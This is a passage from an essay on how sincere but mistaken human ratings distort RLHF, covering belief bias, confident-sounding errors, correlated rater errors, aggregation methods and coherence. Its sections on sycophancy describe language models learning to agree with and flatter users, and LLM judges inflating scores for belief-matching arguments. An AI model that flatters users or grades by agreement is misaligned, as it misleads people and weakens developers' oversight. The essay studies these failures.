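*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018), a meta-analysis that Dube also co-authored, combined the individual responses of 993 people in 22 studies. Average sensitivity was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, and the data favoured practically no difference between the two. Dube's side therefore did better on the main empirical question. Sensitivity was also low. If half the arguments were valid, people with this sensitivity would judge only 62% or 63% of them correctly, even with the best possible threshold.

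However, the meta-analysis does not account for the 1983 results. Dube's team had argued that the strengths of valid arguments are more spread out than those of invalid ones, which would make the simple formula overestimate $d'$ for strict raters and underestimate it for lenient ones. Both points from Evans's second experiment would fall on one curve only if valid arguments had about twice the spread of invalid ones. Trippas and colleagues estimated ratios of only 1.06 and 1.09. So the Plymouth students probably did reason differently about the two kinds of conclusion, even though people in the later studies on average did not.

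The term "response bias" may also suggest a more superficial effect than the data can establish. People may demand less of an argument when they believe its conclusion, or the argument may seem stronger to them, and a developer gets the same inflated grade either way. Trippas and colleagues point out that the two explanations predict the same acceptance rates in this kind of experiment, because only the distance between the argument's apparent strength and the person's threshold for accepting it affects the answer.

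### Better reasoners and time limits

The average across all 993 people also doesn't show how they differed from one another. In one study, 182 people had taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one problem, 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days, and people have to work out how long 5 workers need to make 5 widgets. The answer is 100 days. Trippas and colleagues compared the 111 people who solved at least one problem with the 71 who solved none.

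| Group | Sensitivity, believable | Sensitivity, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at least one | 0.91 | 1.38 |
| Solved none | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The better reasoners did better on both kinds of argument, but their sensitivity was about a third lower when they agreed with the conclusion. The weaker reasoners had little sensitivity to begin with, so it could not fall much. A developer who recruits skilled raters would get more accurate grades overall, but the improvement would be smallest where the raters already agree with the answer.

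Extra time may have a similar effect. *The neural correlates of belief bias* reports that an earlier paper, Trippas, Handley and Verde's *The SDT model of belief bias*, found that belief always affected leniency, but affected accuracy only under certain conditions: complex syllogisms, more able participants and unlimited time. For that paper's second experiment, the meta-analysis estimated the probability that people told valid arguments from invalid ones better when the conclusions were unbelievable. It was 93% without a time limit and 4% with a limit of 10 seconds. Perhaps people use the extra time mainly to look for flaws in conclusions they doubt. Evans's students, who had complex arguments and were told to take their time, fit this pattern.

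This result is not firm, though. Another pair of conditions in the same meta-analysis also tested a 10-second limit, and the probabilities were 47% with it and 19% without it. There is also little reason to think a strict deadline would improve grading. It might remove the difference in how people grade believable and unbelievable conclusions by making them careless about both.

### Comparing two arguments

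RLHF usually asks raters to compare two answers, which gives some protection against leniency. A rater who must say which of two arguments is valid cannot accept both. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, people who made this choice with both syllogisms in view showed no belief bias. When they could see only one set of premises at a time, the bias returned, and they judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately than believable ones. Reading two long answers one after the other is probably closer to the one-at-a-time condition.

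Two answers to a factual question also often have different conclusions, and then a lean towards believable conclusions does not cancel out. We can use the acceptance rates from Evans's second experiment to estimate how much this would matter. Suppose that belief makes an argument seem stronger, and that a rater picks whichever of two arguments seems stronger at the time. If $z$ is the normal-curve position of an argument's acceptance rate, the rater picks the valid argument with probability

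$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_{\text{valid}} - z_{\text{invalid}}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The rate of choosing the valid argument comes to 94% when only the valid argument has a believable conclusion, and falls to 47% when only the invalid one does. A reward model trained on choices from the second case would score the invalid argument slightly higher.

### Everyday political arguments

Raters rarely see syllogisms. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a paper in *Cognition* by the psychologists Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, who studied more realistic material. They wrote arguments about ten political claims, such as that abortion should be legal in the United States. The good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, while the bad ones relied on circular reasoning or on appeals to authority, popularity or tradition.

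In the first experiment, participants rated how true they thought eight of the claims were, then rated the quality of an argument about each. They rated good arguments higher than bad ones, but whether they agreed with the argument affected their ratings about three times as much as its quality did. Stating a belief first might have led people to think it was supposed to count, so in the second experiment half the participants rated the arguments first. The results were the same.

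The third experiment included bad arguments that mixed evidence for and against the claim. On each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions had essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Differences in the evidence therefore cannot explain why left-leaning and right-leaning participants each rated their own side's version higher.

*Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024), a related study by the same group, gives more detailed effect sizes. In it, 152 Americans rated their agreement with beliefs on a seven-point scale and rated 75-word arguments on a six-point scale. Good arguments scored 0.79 points higher than inconsistent ones and 1.45 points higher than appeals to authority. Each extra point of agreement with a belief raised the argument's rating by about 0.325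 points, or about 1.95 points from one end of the belief scale to the other.

Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, got a similar result with 112 people. They told participants to judge how well the evidence supported the conclusion, which is almost exactly what the inference mark in the Monty Hall table measures. Belief still changed ratings by up to 1.2 points, compared with a difference of 0.68 between good and inconsistent arguments. The researchers had suspected that an argument for something people already believe reminds them of other evidence for it, which they then count in the argument's favor. A surprise memory test didn't support this as a general explanation.

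These ratios compare the most extreme difference in belief with whatever difference in quality the researchers wrote into the arguments. If the bad arguments had been worse, quality would have looked more important. It may be more useful to ask how much disagreement it takes to outweigh a given flaw. In the 2024 study, if two people's beliefs were about two and a half points apart, their ratings of the same argument would differ as much as one person's ratings of a good argument and an inconsistent one. To match the difference between a good argument and an appeal to authority, the gap in belief would have to be four and a half points. Gaps of that size are common on contested topics. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) also found the effect outside American politics, among 840 British adults judging arguments about immigration.

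In the 2024 and 2025 studies, belief raised the ratings of good and bad arguments by about the same amount, so it did not make people any less able to tell them apart. However, those analyses treated the rating scales as linear, which is the kind of assumption that caused trouble with syllogisms. *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2023) converted ratings into two categories, applied signal detection theory, and found that people with stronger beliefs about an argument were better at telling good from bad. The effect of belief on overall ratings keeps replicating, but its effect on people's ability to tell good everyday arguments from bad ones is unsettled.

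Replacing people with language models does not avoid the problem. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models graded the persuasiveness of arguments. Bare assertions that matched beliefs a model had acquired in training scored 6 or 7 out of 7. The models often identified an argument as weak but still gave it an inflated score.

### Confident answers and missed errors

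A rater may have no opinion about an answer's conclusion and still be swayed by how it is written. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) by asking models of the time to summarise news, describe products and write how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers scored each output overall from 1 to 5, and a different group checked it for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, contradictions and refusals to answer.

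Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material lowered it much less, probably because anyone can see a refusal, whereas finding a false statement takes work. The error checkers also agreed less with one another about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94).

Some of the outputs were attention checks, which answered a different request from the one shown. Raters correctly marked these down for relevance. But they also reported more factual errors in them, even though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first and then let it affect their answers about specific errors. If so, adding an accuracy box to a rating form will not by itself make raters judge accuracy separately.

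In the main experiment, the researchers added a hidden instruction telling the models to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly. To estimate how many errors the outputs really contained, they checked 300 examples for each error type themselves. Crowdworkers missed some of the factual errors the researchers found, and they missed more in assertive answers than in cautious ones.

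Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. This comparison excludes refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction. Crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, although the researchers found fewer in the complex ones.

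Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. This alone is weak evidence that confidence misleads raters, since good answers may sound more confident. The mismatch between the raters' judgments and the researchers' own checks is stronger evidence, though the researchers knew their hypothesis and describe their annotations as not strictly unbiased. The 2023 models are long obsolete, but the finding is about how people read. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, and I expect the remaining ones to be harder to catch in confident prose.

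### Answers that agree with the rater

Belief can also affect comparisons directly, when a rater prefers the answer that agrees with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested for this in a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, where the user who wrote each question also rated the replies. They described each pair of replies by 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict from these which reply the user had chosen.

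Whether a reply matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of whether raters preferred it. Raters also preferred truthful replies, all else being equal. The finding became a standard explanation for sycophancy in language models, but it is compatible with raters being fairly sensible. If a user's belief is true, a reply that matches it is also correct, and a rater should prefer it.

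*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) separates the two cases by checking whether the user's claim was valid. Across three preference datasets, including the one Sharma's team used, preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest preferences for agreement were often in cases where agreement was appropriate. The paper concludes that the size and even the direction of the pressure towards agreement depend on the claim, the subject, how open the user is to correction and how the developers collected the ratings.

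Asking raters whether a model is biased may not reveal when they are rewarding bias. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. These judgments are consistent from the raters' point of view, since a model that agrees with them seems right to them.

### Would experts do better?

Experts should catch more errors than lay raters because they know more facts. The studies here provide only indirect evidence on whether experts are also less biased. The "experts" in the assertiveness experiment were the paper's authors, who differed from the crowdworkers not only in knowledge but also in motivation and probably in how long they spent. The Cognitive Reflection Test measures a tendency to think twice, not knowledge of a subject.

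Researchers also tend to treat experts' ratings as the correct answers. A 1997 study by Stanovich and West, as described by Deans-Browne and colleagues, used ratings by eight philosophers to help establish which arguments were strong. Participants' own beliefs predicted their ratings better than this standard did. But a study that scores everyone against experts cannot detect a bias that the experts share.

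Belief bias does more harm when a model has information that experts lack than when expert opinion is reliable, because reliable experts lean towards conclusions that are mostly true. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and motivated raters, or carefully combining the judgments of several raters. Both are reasonable ways to find more errors, but neither guarantees that a rater will judge an unwelcome argument fairly.

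### When is it rational to use prior beliefs?

Some philosophers and psychologists would object to calling all of this bias. A reader given a stranger's long proof that 1 equals 2 can sensibly conclude that it contains a mistake before finding one. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues cite a model by Hahn and Oaksford (2007) in which an ideal reasoner's prior beliefs should have a sizeable effect on how good an argument seems.

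Suppose that 80% of arguments for true conclusions are sound, and no arguments for false conclusions are. A rater who is 95% sure of a conclusion should then think an unread argument for it has a 76% chance of being sound. A rater who gives the conclusion only a 10% chance should say 8%. Both then read the argument and find no flaw, but they would miss the flaw in 40% of flawed arguments. By Bayes' theorem, the first rater should now say 89% and the second 18%, even though both read the same argument equally carefully and neither made a mistake in reasoning.

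If their checking improves and only 2% of flawed arguments get past them, the figures become 99% and 81%. So the easier an argument is to check, the less prior belief should matter. This is a good defence of raters who face a long technical answer, but a poor one of Evans's students, who only had to judge whether a conclusion followed from two premises they could see. It also doesn't excuse rating the same sentences differently when their order changes.

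Raters who trust a confident style have a similar defence, because confidence in people is often a sign of knowledge. But in the assertiveness experiment, a one-sentence instruction could make the same models sound confident or unsure, so their tone is weak evidence of what they know.

Even a rational use of prior belief can be bad for supervision, because it hides information the developer needs. Suppose a developer asks a rater to estimate how likely a conclusion is and to grade the argument for it, then combines the two. The rater starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the conclusion is true, and the argument is strong enough to multiply those odds by 6. The correct result is 6 to 9, or a 40% chance. But if the rater's grade for the argument already includes the initial doubt, the developer counts that doubt twice by multiplying 1 to 9 by 6 to 9, and gets about 7%.

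The problem is worse with many raters who share a false belief. Suppose five people like the doubtful rater above read a sound argument and find no flaw. Each has a 40% chance of missing a flaw, independently of the others. If each reports a rational overall judgement, the developer receives five grades of 18%, which average 18%. If each instead reports only whether they found a flaw, the developer can calculate that all five would miss a flaw only about 1% of the time. Starting from the same 8% chance that the argument is sound, the developer can then raise that estimate to 89%.

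The calculation works only if the raters don't all miss the same flaws, and if they can report what they found without being influenced by their opinion of the conclusion. The belief bias experiments give reason to doubt the second condition. Raters' prior beliefs are useful evidence for a developer who only wants a best guess about the conclusion, especially if those beliefs are usually right, but they are much less useful for one who wants to find out when a model has a good argument for something the raters don't yet believe.

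## Do agreement and consistency show that ratings are correct?

Raters can agree because they missed the same errors, so agreement alone doesn't show that their ratings are correct. Developers nevertheless often ask several people to rate the same answer and treat agreement as a sign that the ratings are right. In the news-summary data that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed, at least two people had scored each of 371 summaries, and their scores for factual accuracy matched exactly 68.5% of the time. Most raters tended to give the top score of 7, which would produce the same agreement rate whether the summaries were accurate or the raters had missed the same errors.

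Agreement is good evidence that a rating is correct only if raters would have been unlikely to agree on a wrong one. That likelihood depends on whether they make their mistakes independently.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting majorities in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each voter has the same probability $p$ of being right, $p$ is more than one half, and one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. Then the majority is more likely to be right as the number of voters grows, and the probability approaches 1. For an odd number of voters $n$, it is

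$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each rater is independently right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right with probability $0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3$, or 78%. A majority of eleven is right 92% of the time.

*Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) points out that this result reverses when voters do worse than chance. For example, if only one person in five solves the Monty Hall problem, a majority vote among eleven people will be right about 1% of the time.

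Raters can be right 70% of the time overall and still do worse than chance on some questions. The middle column of the table below is for raters who are each right 90% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. The last column is for raters who share a misconception that makes them all wrong on the same 30% of questions.

| Number of raters | Independent errors | Some misleading questions | One shared misconception |
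|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% | 70% |
| 11 | 92% | 75% | 70% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 75% | 70% |

Keeping raters apart doesn't make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and working conditions. The raters in the middle column do err independently if we consider only one kind of question, such as the misleading ones, but the theorem also assumes that raters are better than chance, and these raters aren't on every kind. With a very large group, the majority is right about as often as the shared evidence points to the truth.

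### When errors are correlated

The same problem limits averages of numerical ratings. Let $\sigma$ be the typical size (standard deviation) of one rater's error, and $\rho$ the correlation between the errors of any two raters. The variance of the average error of $n$ raters is

$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

Averaging more ratings reduces the error from raters' independent mistakes but not the error they share. If each rating has a typical error of 2 points and the correlation between raters' errors is 0.2, the average of 100 ratings has a typical error of 0.91 points, compared with 0.2 if the errors were independent. With that correlation, no number of ratings can bring the error below 0.89 points.

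Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, describe such a group as equivalent to a smaller number of independent sources. The formula for that number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between raters' errors is 0.2, 100 raters provide only as much information as 4.8 independent ones, and adding more raters can't raise that number above 5. Even these figures can be too high, because correlation only measures whether errors rise and fall together. If every rater scores every answer one point too high, the correlation won't reflect that error.

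Most recent measurements of this come from AI models used in place of human raters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Independent models with the same individual error rates would be expected to reach 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more correlated.

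In two studies, adding more models to a panel hardly helped. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models were still worth only about two independent votes on this measure. In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), small models did a different task, checking solutions against a reference answer. Once accuracy was near 89%, taking a majority vote of three models raised it by just 0.06 percentage points.

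People seem to do better. Kohli estimated that ten human raters were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on three sets of sentence tasks. But in those tasks the "correct" answer is whatever most of 100 human annotators chose. If 60 of them shared a misconception, the other 40 would count as mistaken. The estimate is therefore a poor measure of errors that most people share. To measure those, a developer needs answers verified in some other way.

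### Estimating reliability without an answer key

If some raters are better than others, a developer can give them more weight. Abramowitz and colleagues give an example with five independent experts, three of whom are right 60% of the time, one 70% and one 90%. A simple majority of the five is right 82% of the time. The best weight for an expert who is right with probability $p$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which is 0.41 for each of the weakest three, 0.85 for the fourth and 2.2 for the best. The best expert's weight is more than the other four combined, so the weighted vote always follows that expert and is right 90% of the time.

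This requires knowing how reliable each expert is. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate reliability without knowing the right answers. They studied errors in patients' medical records, but researchers now widely use their model to combine labels from crowdworkers.

It assumes that, once we know the true answer to an item, one rater's response says nothing more about another's. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) writes the assumption as

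$$P(y^{(1)},\ldots,y^{(M)} \mid y) = \prod_{m=1}^{M} P(y^{(m)} \mid y)$$

where $y$ is the true answer and $y^{(m)}$ is rater $m$'s response. The procedure usually starts from a provisional set of answers, such as the majority votes. It then alternates between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out. One step uses the current error rates to calculate how probable each possible answer to each item is. The other uses those probabilities to re-estimate how often each rater gives each response when a particular answer is true. A rater who often disagrees with the probable answers loses influence, which changes the probable answers, and the steps repeat until the estimates settle.

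It may seem odd that this can work at all. A simple case shows why it does. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe judge which of two replies is factually correct. The correct reply is equally often the first or the second, and each rater is equally accurate in both cases. If $a_i$ is a rater's accuracy and $A_{ij}$ is how often two raters agree, independence implies

$$2A_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1)$$

Ana and Ben agree on 74% of the pairs, Ana and Chloe on 58%, and Ben and Chloe on 56%. The left-hand sides are therefore 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying Ana's two values and dividing by the third gives

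$$(2a_{\text{Ana}}-1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.16}{0.12} = 0.64$$

so Ana is right 90% of the time. By the same method, Ben is right 80% of the time and Chloe 60%. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) confirms that three informative raters are enough in the general two-answer version, provided the independence assumption holds and the developer knows which way round the answers go. That proviso matters, because raters who were right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time would produce exactly the same agreement rates. The developer has to assume that raters are better than chance.

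Suppose Ben and Chloe both always choose the longer reply, which is correct 60% of the time. Ana is still right 90% of the time, and her errors are unrelated to length. Ben and Chloe agree on every pair, and Ana agrees with each of them 58% of the time. The same calculation gives estimated accuracies of 100% for Ben and Chloe and 58% for Ana. These estimates fit the data perfectly, so more ratings from the same three people would not correct them. A majority vote would also select Ben and Chloe's answers, but the Dawid–Skene model would assign those answers a 100% probability of being correct.

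A few questions with verified answers would expose the problem. On 20 of them, Ana should get about 18 right and the others about 12 each. But the questions would have to include cases where the longer reply is wrong, so the developer has to either suspect which misconception the raters hold or choose a representative sample.

Simulations make the Dawid–Skene model look better than it may be in practice. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that it beat majority voting by 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points with no adversarial annotators, and by 8.7 to 10.8 when simulated annotators made different errors on different classes. Simulated annotators don't share misconceptions unless someone programs them to. With Kohli's nine models, whose errors were strongly correlated, the method got 70.7% of the main set of items right, compared with 72.0%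 for majority voting.

Later models relax some of the assumptions. *Exploiting Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks with Latent Worker/Task Correlation Information* (2020) describes a model that divides each true answer into subtypes, which allows for several workers all doing badly on the same subtype. *AGORA* (2026) addresses cases where quality is a matter of degree, which the Dawid–Skene model fits poorly because it sorts answers into classes. Neither change lets a developer recognise an error that every rater makes.

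### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Raters can sometimes provide more information than their votes, because they also know something about what other people believe. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses this knowledge to find correct minority views. People give an answer and predict how others will answer, as in the Bayesian truth serum, and the method selects the answer that is more popular than they predicted.

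Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it is a large, historic city in the state. The correct answer is no, and those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting votes by confidence doesn't help, because both groups are about equally confident. But people who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, while people who say no expect to be in the minority. The share of yes votes is therefore lower than the average prediction, which makes "no" surprisingly popular.

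Prelec and colleagues explain this with two possible worlds. In the actual world, where Philadelphia is not the capital, 60% of people vote yes. If it were the capital, 90% would. Everyone knows these two figures but not which world they are in. Suppose they at first consider the two worlds equally likely. By Bayes' theorem, a yes voter then thinks there is a 60% chance that Philadelphia is the capital, and so predicts that $0.6 \times 90\% + 0.4 \times 60\% = 78\%$ will vote yes. A no voter thinks the chance is 20% and predicts 66%. The average prediction is 73%, but only 60% vote yes.

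The general proof for two answers works the same way. If people vote for an answer when they find it probable enough, the answer gets more votes in the world where it is true than in the world where it is false. Each person predicts the vote by averaging the vote shares in the two worlds, weighted by how likely they think each world is. Unless people are certain which world they are in, they will underestimate the vote for the correct answer.

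Across 490 yes-or-no items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The art results show how it can correct a shared bias. The average art professional had a 30% chance of saying that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of professionals said so only 10% of the time. Everybody knew that expensive works are rare, and majority voting counted this shared knowledge again with each vote. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to judge a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

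The rule made 48% fewer errors than majority voting on state capitals, but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. Only the general-knowledge study used crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and on 81% of its questions the average prediction was between 40% and 60%. Prelec and colleagues note that people who find predictions too hard may say 50% or guess, which moves the rule's choice towards the majority's. A developer who uses crowdworkers might therefore gain less than the capitals study suggests.

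A minority view wins only if people, on average, predict a larger share for the majority than it actually has. In the earlier Monty Hall example, 80% answered "one half" and the average prediction was only 63%, so the rule chose "one half". Suppose the votes stay the same, but those who believe "one half" expect almost everyone to agree and predict 95%, while those who know the solution also know that most people get it wrong and predict 90%. The average prediction is then 94%, and the rule chooses "two thirds".

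The theorem guarantees the right result only for people who reason correctly from their evidence and understand how votes would differ between the two worlds. That fits the Philadelphia question, where the majority lacks a fact, but it fits the Monty Hall problem less well, because Wilcox's participants had all the facts they needed and drew the wrong conclusion. The rule may still work for mistakes in reasoning, but only if the errors in people's expectations about one another happen to favor the correct answer. If nobody has the evidence needed for a correct answer, asking for predictions will not provide it.

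*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) adapts the rule to rankings, which are closer than yes-or-no answers to what RLHF collects. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) applies the rule to answers from language models and calculates the predictions it needs from the other models' answers. Under that paper's assumptions, the rule does worse on average than a majority vote, and a reversed version does better than both.

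### More coherent but less probable

A developer who can't trust agreement between raters might instead look at how well each rater's ratings and reasons fit together. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that judgements are not more likely to be true because they fit together well.

In their example, a detective believes that a man called Dunnit had a motive for a murder, that credible witnesses say they saw him do it, and that another credible witness says he was 200 miles away at the time. Then the detective learns that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the last witness probably saw. The larger set of beliefs is more coherent because the twin explains the conflicting testimony, but it is less likely to be entirely true because it includes more claims that might be false. If the original beliefs had a 50% chance of all being true, and the claim about the twin had an 80% chance of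 being true given the rest, the larger set has a 40% chance.

A rater who has to justify two conflicting scores may do something similar. The rater could reconcile them by saying that the second question needed a short answer, but might have made up that reason afterward.

Trenton Merricks replied in 1995 that we should look at individual beliefs instead of the whole set. Learning about the twin may make it much more probable that Dunnit is guilty, even though the longer list of claims is more likely to contain an error. His reply seems right, and it weakens the argument considerably. To show that coherence itself is a poor guide, a critic has to compare sets of the same size and starting probability.

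### The impossibility results

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann made such a comparison in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). They imagined independent, equally reliable sources that each report one claim. Let $a_i$ be the prior probability that exactly $i$ of the claims are false, and let $x$ be how likely a source is to report a false claim relative to a true one. For three claims, the probability that all are true after the reports is

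$$P(\text{all true} \mid \text{reports}) = \frac{a_0}{a_0 + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3}$$

$x$ is close to 0 for reliable sources and 1 for useless ones. The following two sets of claims, with illustrative figures, both start with a 10% chance of being entirely true.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one claim is false | 30% | 10% |
| Chance that two are false | 0% | 80% |
| Chance that all three are false | 60% | 0% |
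| Chance that all are true, after reports with $x = 0.1$ | 77% | 85% |
| Chance that all are true, after reports with $x = 0.5$ | 31% | 29% |

Set B is more likely than Set A to be true after reports from reliable sources, but less likely after reports from unreliable ones. Coherence, however, is supposed to depend only on how the claims relate to one another, which doesn't change with the reliability of the sources. So whichever set we call more coherent will be the less probable one for some sources. Bovens and Hartmann concluded that no complete ranking of sets by coherence can always put the more probable set higher. They proposed a partial ranking that leaves pairs like this one unranked.

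Erik Olsson reached a similar result in *Against Coherence* (2005). He considered two independent witnesses who give the same report, each of whom is either perfectly reliable or guessing. He proved that even under these favourable conditions, no informative measure of coherence guarantees that more coherence means a higher probability of truth, other things being equal.

Olsson also stressed that agreement between reports makes them more likely to be true only if each has some credibility of its own and they are sufficiently independent. Suppose five raters say that an answer is correct, and each is twice as likely to say so if it is correct as if it is wrong. Starting from even odds, agreement between independent raters multiplies the odds by $2^5 = 32$ and raises the probability that the answer is correct to 97%. If all five are repeating the same website, the odds only double, and the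 probability rises to 67%. If they would have called the answer correct whether or not it was, the probability stays at 50%.

This applies even more to one rater's judgements, which are rarely independent of each other. Someone who misunderstands a question at the start may give ten consistent judgements that are all wrong for the same reason.

### Weighting people by coherence

In forecasting, however, consistency does seem to be some evidence of accuracy. Karvetski, Olson, Mandel and Twardy (2013) asked people for several logically related probabilities, adjusted each person's answers to make them coherent, and gave more weight to people whose original answers had needed less adjustment. Together, these steps improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average.

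Suppose a rater says there is a 60% chance an answer is correct and, when asked separately, a 70% chance that it is not. These should add up to 100%, but they add up to 130%. Subtracting 15 points from each gives the closest coherent pair, 45% and 55%. A rater who had said 70% and 30% would need no adjustment and would get more weight.

The adjustment has a mathematical guarantee, which goes back to Bruno de Finetti. We can score each probability by its squared distance from 1 if the statement is true, or from 0 if it is false, so lower totals are better. If the answer is correct, the original pair scores $0.4^2 + 0.7^2 = 0.65$ and the adjusted pair scores 0.605. If the answer is incorrect, the original pair scores 0.45 and the adjusted pair scores 0.405. The adjustment lowers the total by 0.045 either way, so a developer can make it without knowing whether the answer is correct.

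Coherent people aren't necessarily more accurate. If the answer is correct, a rater who puts 10% on "correct" and 90% on "incorrect" is coherent but scores 1.62, far worse than the incoherent rater. Giving more weight to coherent people rests on the empirical assumption that carelessness or ignorance tends to produce both incoherence and inaccuracy.

Several later studies have supported that assumption. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave 50 intelligence analysts a task in which the correct probabilities followed from figures they were shown. Making each analyst's answers coherent and then combining them reduced the average error by 61%. However, part of this gain came from averaging, and the task was an exercise in probability, so coherence and accuracy were bound to be closely related.

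Collins and colleagues (2024) analysed six experiments and distinguished two reasons why coherence weighting can work. In tasks like the analysts', following the rules of probability is part of getting the right answer, whereas in general-knowledge tasks, coherence is only a clue that someone knows the answer. They found support for both, but also found that weighting sometimes makes the group less accurate, especially when it strongly favours the most coherent people.

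These findings are compatible with the impossibility results because Bovens, Hartmann and Olsson were looking for a guarantee, and a measure can fail in some cases but still be right more often than not. In 2008, Staffan Angere tested several proposed measures of coherence in computer simulations and found that they could be useful indicators of probability, though none was infallible. The forecasting experiments also compare different people, whose coherence may reflect how much they know or how carefully they think. Bovens, Hartmann and Olsson excluded that connection by holding the reliability of the sources fixed.

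A developer therefore learns more from finding that a rater's beliefs contradict each other than from finding that they are consistent. A contradiction means that at least one belief is wrong, but consistent beliefs can all be wrong too. A developer could have found the contradiction in most of Wilcox's control group without knowing the solution, by asking about both the host and the doors and applying Bayes' theorem. The test would not have shown which belief to correct, though, and someone who had misread the rules could have passed it with a wrong answer.

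## What does a model learn from sincere but mistaken feedback?

Mistaken ratings that pass every consistency test end up in the training data. The damage they do depends mainly on whether raters make the same mistakes on the same questions.

### Random flips and shared misconceptions

Suppose well-informed raters would prefer answer A to answer B in 90% of comparisons. Then 30% of the labels flip at random, as if people had clicked the wrong button. A keeps 70% of its wins and picks up 30% of B's:

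$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

With 30% of the labels flipped, A's win rate falls from 90% to 66%, so A stays ahead. Its lead in the Bradley–Terry model shrinks from $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ to $\ln(0.66/0.34) = 0.66$. In general, flipping a fraction $f$ of the labels multiplies A's distance from 50% by $1-2f$, so no flip rate below one half can reverse the order. As in Condorcet's theorem, the developer can overcome the noise with more data, and a majority of 101 noisy comparisons favours A more than 99.9% of the time. A developer who knows the flip rate can also recover the original 90%, since $(0.66 - 0.3)/(1 - 0.6) = 0.9$.

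Now suppose the errors are concentrated in 30% of the questions. Raters share a misconception about these, as most people do about the Monty Hall problem, but judge the other 70% as well-informed people would. On the questions they misunderstand, they prefer B 90% of the time, so the reward model scores A 2.20 below B. Collecting 10,000 comparisons instead of 25 makes the developer more confident in this ranking, but it is still backwards.

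A misconception reverses the order only if more than half of the raters hold it. If 30% hold it and the rest are well informed, A still wins 66% of comparisons, the same as with random flips.

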